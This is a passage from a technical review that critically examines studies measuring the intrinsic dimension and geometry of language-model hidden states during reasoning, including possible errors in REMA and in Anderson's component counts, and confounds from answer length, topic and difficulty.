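The resemblance is still indirect evidence. Schulte and Rügamer plot the curves together on separate axes, which makes any two quantities that peak in the middle of a network look similar. A real increase in dimension would often make the variance more even too, so the resemblance also fits the usual interpretation.

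Pedashenko and colleagues' results fit the variance reading less well. Across texts, they find only weak correlations between dimension and isotropy, a property closely related to how evenly a cloud spreads over directions. They also estimate that a text's tokens need about 60 straight directions overall, compared with about 10 locally, and conclude that the surface is strongly curved. They infer the figure of 60 indirectly, from the finding that dimension correlates best with the share of variance in the first 60 principal components. They also compare texts, using one cloud per text, whereas Schulte and Rügamer compare layers, using last-token clouds. Variance could therefore determine the profile across layers even if it doesn't determine the differences between texts.

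A more decisive test would compare every layer with Gaussian noise that has the same covariance, the baseline suggested earlier. If the noise reproduced both the shape and the values of the profile, spectral entropy would be enough to explain it.

The peak in the profile can help a researcher choose a layer for a probe even if the peak's height isn't a number of degrees of freedom, provided that the link between the peak and probe accuracy holds for new models. The same is true of the minimum in protein models. But if spectral entropy identified the same layers, it would be the better measure to use because its meaning is clearer. Whether the profile measures dimension matters much more for the reasoning-manifold hypothesis, which is a claim about dimension itself.

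## Comparing correct and wrong answers

A low intrinsic dimension cannot identify good reasoning by itself. A more direct test is to compare the hidden states for a model's correct answers with those for its wrong ones. Li and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind in *REMA*, and they report that the hidden states for wrong answers lie unusually far from those for correct ones. However, judging by some of their published numbers, they may have made a calculation error, and it isn't clear that the correct and wrong answers differ in the quality of their reasoning.

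### How REMA compares the two groups

Li and colleagues give a model each question once, without worked examples. They count an answer as correct if it matches the reference answer exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. At each layer, they mean-pool the hidden states to get one cloud of points for correct answers and one for wrong answers. They estimate each cloud's intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, using the line fit, and use KSG to estimate the mutual information between the cloud and the embedded reference answers.

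To measure how far a wrong answer is from the correct ones, they take its average Euclidean distance to the five nearest correct answers. The baseline is the same average for each correct answer, excluding, by their description, the answer itself. They also train a support vector classifier to separate the two groups with a boundary that may be curved, and test it on answers that weren't in its training data. Finally, they look for the "divergence point" where each failure begins, defined as the first layer at which a wrong answer's distance exceeds the baseline average by more than two standard deviations.

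The main comparison covers five models with between 3 and 11 billion parameters. Llama3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B process only text, while LLaVA-OneVision 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 3B and Llama3.2 11B also accept images. All five answered questions from GSM8K (1,319 problems), MATH (500 competition problems) and GPQA (448 multiple-choice science questions). The three image models also answered questions from four visual datasets:

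- MathVista has 1,000 mathematics questions about figures.
- AI2D has about 3,090 questions about school science diagrams.
- VQAv2 has 2,000 questions about photographs.
- SNLI-VE has 2,000 pairs of an image and a sentence, and the model judges whether the image supports or contradicts the sentence.

This makes 27 combinations of model and dataset.

### Dimension

Li and colleagues plot intrinsic dimension for four of the model and dataset combinations. The estimates for Qwen3-4B lie roughly between 6 and 14 on MATH and between 6 and 21 on GSM8K. For Llama3.2 11B they are about 18 to 33 on SNLI-VE and 2 to 10 on MathVista. Correct and wrong answers both have values in these ranges, and Li and colleagues find no consistent pattern in which group is higher, so low dimension does not indicate correct reasoning in their data.

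The measured values show that the point clouds have some structure. Evenly spread noise in the 2,560 dimensions of Qwen3-4B's hidden states would give estimates of about 210 with 87 points and 250 with 413, the sizes of the two groups on MATH. But noise with very uneven variance could also give an estimate around 10 if its participation ratio were about 15. Without a comparison against noise with the same covariance, the measured values don't establish that either group lies on a curved surface.

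In an earlier study, *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024), Yin, Srinivasa and Chang did find that correct answers tended to have a lower dimension than wrong ones. They estimated a separate dimension for each answer instead of one for the whole cloud. They had two Llama-2 models answer 2,000 questions from each of four question-answering datasets, then applied the Levina–Bickel formula to the last token's hidden state at the layer just after the one where the estimates peaked.

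The strength of this difference is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher dimension than a randomly chosen correct one, with 0.5 being chance. Without worked examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model's average AUROC was 0.737, or 0.746 with a correction for uneven density. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly, scored 0.694. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the corrected method scored 0.764 and semantic entropy 0.736.

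Yin and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer mixes two distributions, the human text in the prompt and the model's own invention, and that this mixture is more complex than a truthful continuation. A simpler possibility is that wrong answers are outliers, which Li and colleagues test directly with distances. Yin and colleagues used each point's 500 nearest neighbours, a quarter of the sample, and at that scale an isolated point gets a high estimate whatever the local surface looks like. For example, if two of a point's neighbours are at distances of 6 and 8, one divided by the logarithm of their ratio gives an estimated dimension of 3.5. If the point moves 10 units away at right angles to the other points, the distances become 11.7 and 12.8 and the estimate rises to 10.7, even though the other points haven't moved.

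### Distance from the correct answers

Li and colleagues found that in all 27 combinations, wrong answers were 21% to 73% farther from the correct answers than the correct answers were from each other.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Wrong to correct | Correct to correct | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 22.3% | 33.38 | 25.16 | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 17.4% | 41.58 | 30.22 | 38% |
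| Qwen3-4B | GPQA | 26.4% | 37.31 | 29.40 | 27% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | MATH | 13.6% | 48.47 | 39.95 | 21% |
| Llama3.2 11B | SNLI-VE | 76.6% | 1.45 | 0.91 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | VQAv2 | 66.4% | 40.94 | 23.73 | 73% |

The distances are averages over all layers, but the last few layers contribute the most because distances are largest there. For Qwen3-4B on GPQA, the last four of the 36 layers contribute 41% of the total and the first 18 contribute 13%.

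All the differences were statistically significant, with t-statistics between 5.4 and 58.9. The excess remained in the three cases where Li and colleagues tried other ways of combining the token states, such as using only the last token. It also appeared in larger models. On SNLI-VE it was 64% for Llama3.2 90B and 79% for Qwen2.5-VL 72B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, it was 20% on GPQA.

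Distance from the region of correct reasoning is directly relevant to the claim that failures leave that region, and would be even if the region had a high dimension.

Li and colleagues also relate the excess to difficulty. They report a correlation with accuracy of +0.598, and their table likewise shows the largest deviations on the easier tasks. Their text, however, describes the correlation as negative, meaning that errors deviate more on harder tasks, and suggests that the manifold is narrower there. The positive correlation comes almost entirely from the difference between text and image datasets, because the image datasets have both higher accuracies and larger deviations. The rank correlation is about 0.1 within the 15 text combinations and about −0.1 within the 12 image combinations. The data therefore do not support the idea that the manifold is narrower for harder tasks.

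### A possible error in the baseline

In an appendix, Li and colleagues list the distances for Qwen3-4B on GPQA layer by layer. Two of these tables appear to have their column labels swapped. They show larger distances for correct answers at every layer, and the averages over the layers, 37.31 and 29.40, are the same as in the main results but with the labels reversed. Li and colleagues discuss the first table as though wrong answers had the larger distances. In discussing the second, they follow the printed labels and suggest that wrong reasoning may "collapse" into a compact region, an explanation that is unnecessary if the labels are swapped.

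The first of these tables also points to a more serious problem. It gives the average distance to the nearest 5, 10, 15 and 20 correct answers, so subtraction shows how far away each successive group of five neighbours is. These are the results for the final layer, with the labels corrected:

| Neighbours | From correct answers | From wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th | 139.6 | 176.9 |
| 6th to 10th | 193.6 | 194.4 |
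| 11th to 15th | 205.7 | 206.3 |
| 16th to 20th | 213.5 | 213.7 |

The groups differ only in the first row. If wrong answers lay away from the region of correct ones, we would expect their 6th to 20th neighbours to be farther away too.

The pattern is what would result if the calculation had counted each correct answer as its own nearest neighbour. The average over five neighbours would then include one distance of zero and be about a fifth too low. The four real distances would average 139.6 × 5/4 = 174.5, almost the same as the 176.9 for wrong answers. Even if the two groups did not differ, this error would make the average distance for wrong answers appear higher than for correct ones by about 25% with 5 neighbours, 11% with 10, 7% with 15 and 5% with 20. The differences in the table are 27%, 11%, 7% and 5%.

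Li and colleagues say they excluded each answer from its own neighbours and will release their code only once the paper is accepted, so the error is not confirmed. The same numbers could arise if nearly every correct answer had one almost identical partner, but nothing about GPQA suggests this.

The accuracy on GPQA makes it more plausible that the two groups are the same there. The five models in the main comparison scored between 20.6% and 26.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the models mostly guessed, their correct answers were mostly lucky, and there would be little reason for the hidden states of correct and wrong answers to differ.

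If the same error affected every dataset, it would account for most of the results on text. Ten of the 15 text combinations have an excess between 21% and 28%, close to what the error alone would produce. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, raising the baseline from 25.16 to 31.45 would reduce the excess from 33% to about 6%. Most of the results on images would hold but be weaker. For example, the excess for Qwen2.5-VL on VQAv2 would fall from 73% to about 38%. Anyone with the hidden states could quickly check for the error by printing each correct answer's smallest neighbour distance and looking for zeros.

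### The classifier and the divergence layer

The classifier doesn't use these distances, so it is a separate test. Li and colleagues report that its accuracy is far above chance, rises with depth and is sometimes nearly perfect. But in the four plots they show, the accuracies are only about 60% to 80%. Always predicting "wrong" would be right 82.6% of the time for Qwen3-4B on MATH and 77.7% on GSM8K.

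The classifier may still have learned something. Li and colleagues gave the two classes equal weight in training, which can lower overall accuracy when one class is much larger. A classifier that correctly identifies 70% of the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 70%, below the 82.6% from always predicting "wrong", but it has found a difference between them. Reporting the two rates separately, or an AUROC like Yin and colleagues', would show how much of the accuracy comes from telling correct answers from wrong ones.

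Li and colleagues also show two-dimensional maps of the final-layer states on SNLI-VE, in which wrong answers tend to lie around the edges of the clusters of correct answers. The algorithms that produce these maps are designed to keep neighbouring points together and often distort larger distances, so the maps are more useful as illustrations than as measurements.

The divergence layer is meant to show where reasoning goes off track, but the rule finds no such layer for most wrong answers. Qwen2.5-VL 3B gave about 818 wrong answers on AI2D, and only 115, or 14%, crossed the threshold of two standard deviations. On MathVista, 111 of about 442 did, or 25%. The rest stayed within the normal range of correct answers at every layer, even though the possible mistake in the baseline would make the threshold too easy to cross.

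Some correct answers must cross the threshold too. If their distances followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% would exceed it at any one layer, and more would do so at least once in 36 layers. Li and colleagues don't report how many did, so we can't tell how many of the 115 crossings reflect failed reasoning.

The layer where the divergence first appears also depends on the threshold. On MathVista, the first crossing is most often in the first eight layers if the threshold is one standard deviation, and in layers 24 to 31 if it is two. The hidden states are also averaged over the whole answer, including everything the model wrote after its first mistake, so a divergence in an early layer does not show that the reasoning went wrong early. Hidden states in the first few layers depend heavily on the words themselves, so a divergence there may only mean that the answer contains unusual words.

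### Mutual information

Li and colleagues report that mutual information estimates start relatively high and fall with depth for both correct and wrong answers. They also report higher estimates for correct answers in the early layers, and conclude that correct reasoning contains more useful information about the answer from the start.

Since the exact values are almost certainly the same at every layer, the fall must come from the estimator. The growing scale of the hidden states could be enough to cause it.

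In the GPQA results for Qwen3-4B, distances between neighbouring hidden states grow about 95-fold, from 1.85 in the first layer to 176.86 in the last. Li and colleagues' version of KSG measures closeness by the largest difference in any coordinate. Hidden states have 2,560 coordinates, so two that are 177 apart must differ by at least 177/√2,560, or 3.5, in at least one of them. The answer embeddings are the same at every layer and have length 1, so no two can differ by more than 2 in any coordinate. By this measure, all the answer embeddings are closer to each other than a last-layer hidden state is to its neighbours, and KSG returns zero when this happens. The coordinates of real embeddings differ by much less than 2, so the estimate would begin to shrink well before the last layer.

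Li and colleagues plot mutual information for MATH and GSM8K, not GPQA. But the average distances for Qwen3-4B are similar on all three, so the same growth probably occurs. The mutual information estimates fall from around 1 towards 0, as this account predicts.

This alternative explanation depends on whether Li and colleagues rescaled the hidden states before estimating mutual information. They describe standardising the data for the classifier but mention no such step for this estimate. They used the Python package *Non-parametric Entropy Estimation Toolbox*, whose introductory examples pass raw values to the estimator. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation. One could do so by rescaling each layer's states to match the scale of the answers and checking whether the estimates still fall.

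The maximum value that KSG can return does not explain the early advantage of correct answers. On MATH, with 87 correct and 413 wrong answers, the maximum is 2.75 nats for the correct group and 4.32 nats for the wrong group, so it would favour the wrong answers. The estimates are also far below both maximums.

A more likely cause is that the average includes the hidden states of the answer itself. If the model writes "18", the state at that token is averaged in, and in early layers this state mostly identifies the token. This raises the mutual information with the reference answer if the reference is also 18, but not if it is 24. Correct answers would then have higher mutual information because they contain the reference answer, regardless of the reasoning before it. Stopping the average before the model states its answer would remove most of this effect, although a chain of thought often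 mentions the result earlier.

The two groups also contain different questions. Short whole-number answers are easier to match exactly than long expressions with fractions and roots, so they are probably more common among the correct answers. Sentence-BERT may arrange short numbers differently from long formulas, which would change the estimate even if the model processed both equally well. Li and colleagues don't report results from the package's shuffle test, so it is unclear whether the estimates exceed chance.

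### What exact matching separates

The accuracies in *REMA* are surprisingly low on text tasks. Qwen3-4B got only 22.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 87.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base, the version before instruction training. The gap is also large on MATH, where *REMA* reports 17.4% and the technical report gives 54.1%. On GPQA, the figures are 26.4% and 36.9%.

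Li and colleagues used a later, instruction-trained version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The hosting company Featherless lists a GSM8K score of 80.4% for this model on its page for a derived model, *Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 Math*. That page is a weaker source than a developer's report. Published scores also often use different prompts, but prompting differences alone rarely lower a score from 80% to 22% unless they change how the model presents its answer.

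One explanation is that exact matching rejected correct answers because of their format. If the reference is "18" and the model ends with "18 dollars" or "The answer is 18", the texts don't match. If the model really solved 80.4% of the problems, about three quarters of the answers in the wrong group were right. The comparison would then mainly be between answers in the reference's format and answers in other formats. Their hidden states would differ because the model wrote different words, but the difference would have little to do with failed reasoning.

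The model may also have given short answers without writing out any steps. Language models are much less accurate at arithmetic problems when they answer immediately, so 22.3% might be the true accuracy. The answers would then be sorted correctly, but the averaged states would cover only a few tokens and contain no information about chains of thought. Li and colleagues don't give their prompts or any sample answers, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. They do acknowledge that exact matching could put nearly correct reasoning in the wrong group.

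Sorting answers into correct and wrong is more reliable for the image datasets. Qwen2.5-VL 3B scored 97.8% on SNLI-VE, so exact matching can't have rejected many correct answers there. But the image tasks usually need answers of only a word or two, so the data with the most reliable labels and the largest deviations contain the least written reasoning.

Short answers complicate the comparison because states cluster by the word the model chose. On VQAv2, for example, many questions have the answer "yes" or "2", so the state for a correct "yes" has many correct neighbours. The state for a wrong answer such as "surfboard rack" has few, because hardly any question has that answer. Its large distance from correct states would then reflect how rare the answer is rather than that it is wrong. One could check for this by comparing correct and wrong uses of the same word.

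### Length, topic and difficulty

Even if answers were sorted perfectly, correct and wrong ones would differ in many ways besides correctness, including length, which is easy to overlook. Averaging over more tokens reduces random variation, so the averaged states of long answers scatter less than those of short ones. Suppose that token states vary independently around the same centre in every answer. The squared distance between two averages is then proportional to 1/T₁ + 1/T₂, where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tokens. If correct answers have 40 tokens and wrong ones have 10, this is 1/40 + 1/40 = 0.05 for two correct answers and 1/10 + 1/40 = 0.125 for a wrong and a correct one. The second distance is 58% longer, although only length differs. If the wrong answers had 160 tokens instead, they would be about 21% closer to the correct answers than the correct answers are to each other, which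 could hide a real deviation.

Topic has a similar effect. Models usually solve some kinds of problem more often than others, so some topics have many correct answers and others have few. Suppose answers on the same topic are 25 apart, answers on different topics are 40 apart, and the model has solved only two geometry problems. Of the five correct answers nearest to a wrong geometry answer, two are at distance 25 and three are at distance 40, so the average distance is (2 × 25 + 3 × 40)/5 = 34. In a topic with many correct answers, the average is 25. The wrong geometry answer is 36% farther away because few correct answers share its topic.

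Difficulty matters for the same reason even within a topic. Hard problems have longer statements, rarer words and more complicated expressions, and by definition they yield fewer correct answers. A hidden state that identifies a problem as hard therefore also predicts a wrong answer, even before the model makes a mistake. Both a classifier and a measure of distance to correct answers can detect this difficulty instead of the mistake itself. Yin and colleagues' results are open to the same objection, since a question about an obscure fact is likely to be both unusual and difficult.

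The best control is to have the model answer each question many times, choosing tokens with some randomness, and to compare correct and wrong answers to the same question. Topic, difficulty and the reference answer are then the same in both groups. The researcher can also pair answers of similar length and check correctness with a method that ignores formatting. This design excludes questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The sample is smaller as a result, but it no longer includes comparisons between easy and hard questions, which cause most of the confounding.

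A check that takes less compute is to repeat the analysis on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model generates an answer. If that state separates correct answers from wrong ones as well as the averaged states do, the separation reflects the question. Only an improvement in separation during the answer could be evidence about the reasoning.

### Later comparisons

*REMA*'s submission history lists only the original version from September 2025, so the contradictory correlation and the swapped columns remain uncorrected. Later researchers have compared correct and wrong answers by following the hidden states through the text instead of averaging them.

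*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measures how much the hidden state changes over the course of the text and from layer to layer. Because reasoning traces vary in length, the study rescales them to a common length before comparing them. In a model trained for reasoning, both kinds of change tend to be larger when the answer is correct. The gap in change over the text is concentrated near the end and spread over many of the higher layers, while the gap in change between layers appears at only a few depths. In a comparison model without reasoning training, correct and wrong answers differ little.

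The contrast between the two models makes it less likely that the difference comes from the questions alone, since difficult questions would presumably affect both. But putting traces on a common scale aligns their beginnings and ends without removing other effects of length. A wrong trace may end in repeated phrases, or stop at a length limit before the model states an answer, and either could reduce the change near the end. Repeating the comparison using only traces that finish normally would help check for this. The result concerns how far states move, which is separate from how many directions they move in, because a trajectory can take large steps along a single line.

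*Landscape of Thoughts* (Zhou et al., 2026) puts this difference to practical use. It develops a tool for visualising reasoning trajectories and adapts it into a small verifier that judges whether a trajectory is correct. The paper reports that the verifier improves accuracy and increases the gains from using more computation on each question. All candidate answers to a question share its topic and difficulty, so these can't help a verifier choose among them. A verifier that chooses well must be using something in the answers themselves, though that could still be their length or style.

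## The dimension of reasoning traces across models and tasks

Several groups have estimated the dimension of hidden states while language models work on problems, without separating correct answers from wrong ones. Most of their local estimates lie between 5 and 40, while counts of linear directions reach 501. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups measured different sets of hidden states. Some sets were taken at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Sets from single written-out answers often have dimensions below 10, close to the values for ordinary documents.

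### Which hidden states each study uses

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, give 28 models multiple-choice questions and keep the hidden state at the end of each question. Anderson also estimates dimension at the end of the prompt, although other measurements in the same paper follow the chain of thought. Polo, Chun and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability During Reasoning in Large Language Models*, take one state per problem, always at the same point in a rigidly formatted solution.

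The other three studies record the states a model passes through as it writes. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* pools the openings of 50 solutions. Ma and colleagues analyse each answer separately, as does *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Cloud | Points | Estimator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | End of the question | One per question | Levina–Bickel, TwoNN, Gride | Mostly 5 to 37 |
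| Anderson | End of the prompt, final layer | Subsamples of 164 to 7,473 problems | Levina–Bickel, k = 10 | 15 to 25 |
| Polo and colleagues | Same point in each solution, layer 20 | 256 in the main dataset | TwoNN | About 10 |
| *Unveiling the Reasoning Process* | First 30 generated tokens of 50 solutions | At most 1,500 | Levina–Bickel, k = 20 | Lowest in the middle layers |
| Ma and colleagues | All generated tokens of one answer, final layer | At most 15,000 | TLE, k = 20 | Often below 10 |
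| Masoomi and colleagues | All generated tokens of one solution | One per token | A spectral measure | Higher for harder problems |

When each question contributes one point to the cloud, a more varied set of questions will tend to raise the dimension. The studies also measure at different scales. Twenty neighbours are about 1% of a 1,500-point cloud but 10% of the cloud for a 200-token answer, so the estimate for the answer describes much coarser structure.

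### Before the model starts to write

Joshi and colleagues use questions about grammar, news topics, sentiment, academic subjects, and cause and effect. Their dimension estimates for the causal, sentiment, and topic questions all fall within the range of 5 to 37, so the size of an estimate does not distinguish reasoning tasks from others.

They also look for the layer at which a model settles on an answer, by applying its final output step to the hidden state at every layer. On science and technology questions, accuracy rises most sharply just after a peak in the dimension of the update that a layer's small network adds to the hidden state. On simple arithmetic, accuracy in the larger models starts to rise just after a low in the dimension of the hidden state itself. Although the two results concern different vectors, they give no single geometric sign that a model has settled on an answer.

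The final layer's dimension also does not reliably predict accuracy. Among Llama models the correlation is negative, but its strength varies greatly between datasets. The correlation disappears when Joshi and colleagues include every model that beats the baseline, and they call the measure a very weak proxy for generalisation.

Anderson compares Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-70B in four domains: GSM8K mathematics, the classification of US Supreme Court opinions, GPQA science questions and HumanEval programming tasks. The local estimate of intrinsic dimension stays between 15 and 25, while the number of principal components needed for 95% of the variance ranges from 92 to 501. Anderson computes both from the last prompt token. The gap in mathematics between 501 components and a local dimension of about 20 therefore reflects how the questions differ, rather than how representations change during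 a chain of thought.

Anderson also counts principal components within each solution, using the states of its generated tokens, and reports the ratio of the two counts. Dividing the first count by this ratio gives the within-solution count.

| Domain | Problems | Components across problems, 8B and 70B | Components within a solution, 8B and 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 and 274 | 51 and 280 |
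| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 and 501 | 51 and 51 |
| Science | 500 | 237 and 235 | 51 and 228 |
| Code | 164 | 115 and 92 | 103 and 84 |

Anderson concludes from these counts that legal reasoning "crystallises" in the larger model while mathematical reasoning stays the same. But the counts repeat suspiciously: three across problems are exactly 501, and four within solutions are exactly 51. A program would return these numbers if it kept only 500 components in one calculation and 50 in the other, and added one to the limit whenever those components fell short of 95%.

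If this is what happened, mathematics needs more than 500 components in both models, and the equal values are not evidence that scale leaves it unchanged. The count for law would still fall, from above 500 to 274. But most of the tenfold drop in the ratio for law, from 9.82 to 0.98, which Anderson calls "untangling", would come from lifting a limit on the count within solutions. The paper's discussion also gives a ratio of about 1.1 for the smaller model instead of 9.82, which would leave almost no drop. Anderson plans to release the code once a journal or conference accepts the paper, and the number of components the code keeps would confirm or rule out this explanation.

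Sample size also makes the domains hard to compare. The cloud for code has 164 points, so its count cannot exceed 163. Code may look more compact than mathematics as much because of this limit as because of how models represent programs.

### When the nearest neighbours are adjacent tokens

Neighbour-based estimators require independent points, but successive states in a written answer depend on one another. If a state's nearest neighbours are the states just before and after it, the estimate reflects the dimension of the path rather than that of any surface the path may lie on.

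A random walk shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each state is the previous one plus a fresh random step in 4,096 dimensions. The steps are nearly at right angles to each other, so a thousand of them move in about a thousand directions. Squared distances add, which puts the state j steps away at a distance of √j, measured in steps. The 20 nearest neighbours of a state are then the ten before it and the ten after it, at distances of √1, √1, √2, √2 and so on up to √10, √10. The Levina–Bickel formula gives

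d̂ = 19 / [log(10/1) + log(10/2) + … + log(10/9)] = 19 / 7.92 = 2.4.

With more neighbours the estimate approaches 2, because a ball of radius r contains about 2r² states however many directions the walk takes. TwoNN gives an estimate of about 80. A state's two nearest neighbours are the previous and next states, and their distances from it differ by only about 1.2% on average because random steps vary slightly in length. The estimated dimension of the same walk is therefore 2.4 or 80 depending on the estimator, and neither is the dimension of a surface containing the states.

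In 1986, James Theiler proposed excluding neighbours that are close in time when estimating the dimension of chaotic signals. For the random walk, excluding the 50 states on either side of each state raises the Levina–Bickel estimate from 2.4 to 24, and longer exclusions raise it further. If a trace keeps returning to the same low-dimensional surface, the estimate should settle once the exclusion is long enough.

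Steps in real traces tend to partly reverse the previous step, unlike those in a random walk, at least in the final layer. Anderson measures the cosine between consecutive steps, which is 1 when the trace continues in a straight line and averages 0 for a random walk. The average is about −0.4 in every domain for both models. Anderson attributes this to opposing effects of attention and the small networks that follow it, and suggests that it is a universal property of reasoning in transformers.

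However, points with no sequential structure give a similar value. If the states are independent draws around a fixed centre, a step that lands far out in some direction is usually followed by a step back, and the expected cosine is −0.5. If each state instead has a correlation of ρ with the previous one, and the correlation decays geometrically with the number of steps between states, the cosine is −(1 − ρ)/2. A value of −0.4 corresponds to ρ = 0.2. The final-layer states therefore seem to scatter around a centre, with each state depending only weakly on the previous one. This is unsurprising, because the final layer has to predict the next token, and successive tokens can be as different as "the" and "17".

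Adjacent tokens may therefore distort final-layer estimates less than the random walk suggests. The problem could be worse in the middle layers, where states may change more slowly. Repeated tokens can also make non-adjacent points dependent. A solution that contains twenty equals signs may have twenty similar states scattered through the text, which the estimator will treat as neighbours.

Dependence between states also reduces the effective sample size. If successive states have a correlation of 0.9, an average over 1,000 of them is about as precise as an average over 53 independent ones. States from the same answer also share a topic, so error bars should come from resampling whole questions. Ma and colleagues do this by resampling prompts rather than tokens.

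### The dip in the middle layers

The GSM8K analysis in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process* finds that dimension falls in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. Its cloud contains states from up to 30 tokens of each solution, and the analysis uses 20 neighbours per state without excluding adjacent tokens. If the middle layers group states by problem and the outer layers group them by word, all 20 neighbours can come from one short stretch of text in the middle layers but come from many problems in the outer ones. The dip may therefore reflect a change in which states are neighbours. The sample is also limited because 30 tokens are often only enough to restate the question or start on the first step.

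The paper interprets the dip as the formation of abstract rules, but its better evidence for such rules comes from sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern with different words. In roughly the same layers as the dip, the hidden states for the two vocabularies become more alike, as measured by a normalised version of HSIC. A linear probe trained on one vocabulary also becomes better at identifying the pattern in the other, while the identity of the visible word becomes harder to recover.

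These results suggest that the middle layers represent the pattern separately from the words. The results come from artificial sequences, not the GSM8K solutions, so they do not explain the dip. Cheng and colleagues also found that abstract information becomes easy to extract in the middle layers, but the dimension of their last-token clouds was highest in those layers. A fall in dimension is therefore not a general sign of abstraction.

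### Ma and colleagues' low-dimensional traces

Ma and colleagues use questions from the "Other" part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and let each model write up to 15,000 tokens. They report that the dimension of the trace falls from layer to layer, often to below 10, and that newer models settle at low values more consistently than older or weaker ones. Such values are not unusual for text, however. Viswanathan and colleagues obtained about 10 for the tokens of single documents, and nearly all the well-formed texts that Pedashenko and colleagues analysed had dimensions between 5 and 15.

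Ma and colleagues tested at least 11 models, though the exact number is unclear. They list four Gemma 3 models and three DeepSeek-R1 models distilled into Qwen, but give only the smallest and largest sizes for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. If they tested every standard size in both Qwen series, excluding mixture-of-experts versions, the total would be 20.

The choice of estimator is also slightly unclear. A figure caption calls it the "Two-Nearest-Neighbor local estimator, TLE", which combines the names of two different methods. The methods section describes only TLE, the tight local intrinsic dimensionality estimator, with k = 20, so the paper probably used that. TLE uses distances between pairs of neighbours as well as distances from the central point, which gives it more measurements from a small neighbourhood. These measurements reuse the same 20 points, so they don't help if the points are adjacent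 tokens. The printed sum also includes some pairs that contain the central point, and the formula divides by zero for those pairs. The software must have handled them somehow, but the paper doesn't explain how.

Ma and colleagues report that the vocabulary embeddings, the vectors in the model's lookup table, have an intrinsic dimension close to the ambient dimension in every model. They infer that the model has room for a wide range of concepts and that the low dimension of its reasoning traces arises during inference.

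Neighbour-based estimators should not return such high values. The approximation used earlier gives a TwoNN score of only about 460 for 150,000 points, roughly the size of Qwen's vocabulary, even when the points are noise that varies equally in 4,096 directions. For the 896 dimensions of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, it gives about 200. TLE would have to avoid a bias that TwoNN and Levina–Bickel share to get close to the ambient dimension, and the vectors it measures are almost certainly less evenly spread than noise. Ma and colleagues do not test TLE on data of known dimension.

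One possible explanation is that they used a different measure for the table. A linear measure can come much closer to the ambient dimension; Hadfield's reached 85% of the available dimensions for BERT's vocabulary. A linear count for the vocabulary and a neighbour-based estimate for the traces could therefore differ enormously even if the two point clouds had the same shape. A numerical problem in the TLE calculation could also be responsible. Until someone repeats the measurement, the contrast between a full-dimensional vocabulary and low-dimensional reasoning is weak evidence that inference compresses anything.

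In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues add question types one at a time, up to thirteen, and find that the dimension of the traces grows. It grows more slowly in models whose vocabulary has a higher estimated dimension, and they conclude that a richer vocabulary stabilises reasoning. But they define the dimension as a summary of separate estimates for each prompt, and such a summary has no general reason to rise as the prompts become more varied. One would expect a rise if they instead pooled the states from all prompts into one cloud, because this adds differences between topics and increases the number of points.

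### Information volume

Because dimension alone does not predict performance, Ma and colleagues also calculate each trace's information volume. For a trace of T states with d coordinates each, subtract the average state and put the results in the columns of a matrix Z. The information volume is

V = ½ log det(I + (d/T) ZZᵀ).

If λᵢ is the variance along the trace's i-th principal component, this equals ½ Σ log(1 + dλᵢ). It is large when the trace varies substantially in many straight directions.

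If the states followed a Gaussian distribution, V would be the mutual information, in nats, between a state and a copy of it with random noise of variance 1/d added to each coordinate. This measures how many states one could tell apart despite the noise. It does not measure information about the correct answer, so a model that wrote varied nonsense could have a high V.

V depends strongly on the length of the answer. Suppose the states have 4,096 coordinates with an average variance of 1, and the variance is spread evenly over all the directions the states can span. V is then about 2,600 nats for a trace of 500 tokens and about 4,860 nats for a trace of 1,000 tokens. Models trained for reasoning usually write longer answers and also score higher on reasoning tests, so V could be linked to performance through length alone.

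V also depends on the length of the hidden-state vectors, which usually grows with depth. Making every state ten times longer adds up to 2.3 nats to V for each direction, or about 1,150 nats for a trace of 500 tokens, without changing the states' arrangement. Ma and colleagues find that V rises from layer to layer while dimension falls, and conclude that deeper layers remove noise and amplify information relevant to the task. Dividing each layer's states by their typical length would show whether any of the rise in V remains.

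### The combined score

Ma and colleagues combine three quantities into a "reasoning health" score:

H = log(D_world) × V / exp(0.1 × D_stim).

D_world is the dimension of the vocabulary embeddings and D_stim is the dimension of the traces. The score uses no answers or labels. Its Spearman rank correlation with published results exceeds 0.9 on every benchmark considered, which would make it a good way to rank models without testing them.

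They say they fixed the constant at 0.1 in advance for all models so that dimension would matter without dominating the score. They show no results for other values. Raising D_stim from 5 to 10 lowers the score by 39% with a constant of 0.1, but would lower it by 78% with a constant of 0.3, which could change the ranking of models.

More seriously, the score tends to increase with model size. If D_world is close to the ambient dimension, log(D_world) is roughly the logarithm of the hidden state's width. V also rises with width. The hidden states of the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models have 896 and 8,192 coordinates. Assuming 500 tokens, the same variance per coordinate and the same even spread as before, the largest model has a V about 60% higher and a log(D_world) about 33% higher. Its score is then 2.1 times that of the smallest model, whose traces would need about 7.5 fewer dimensions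 to match it.

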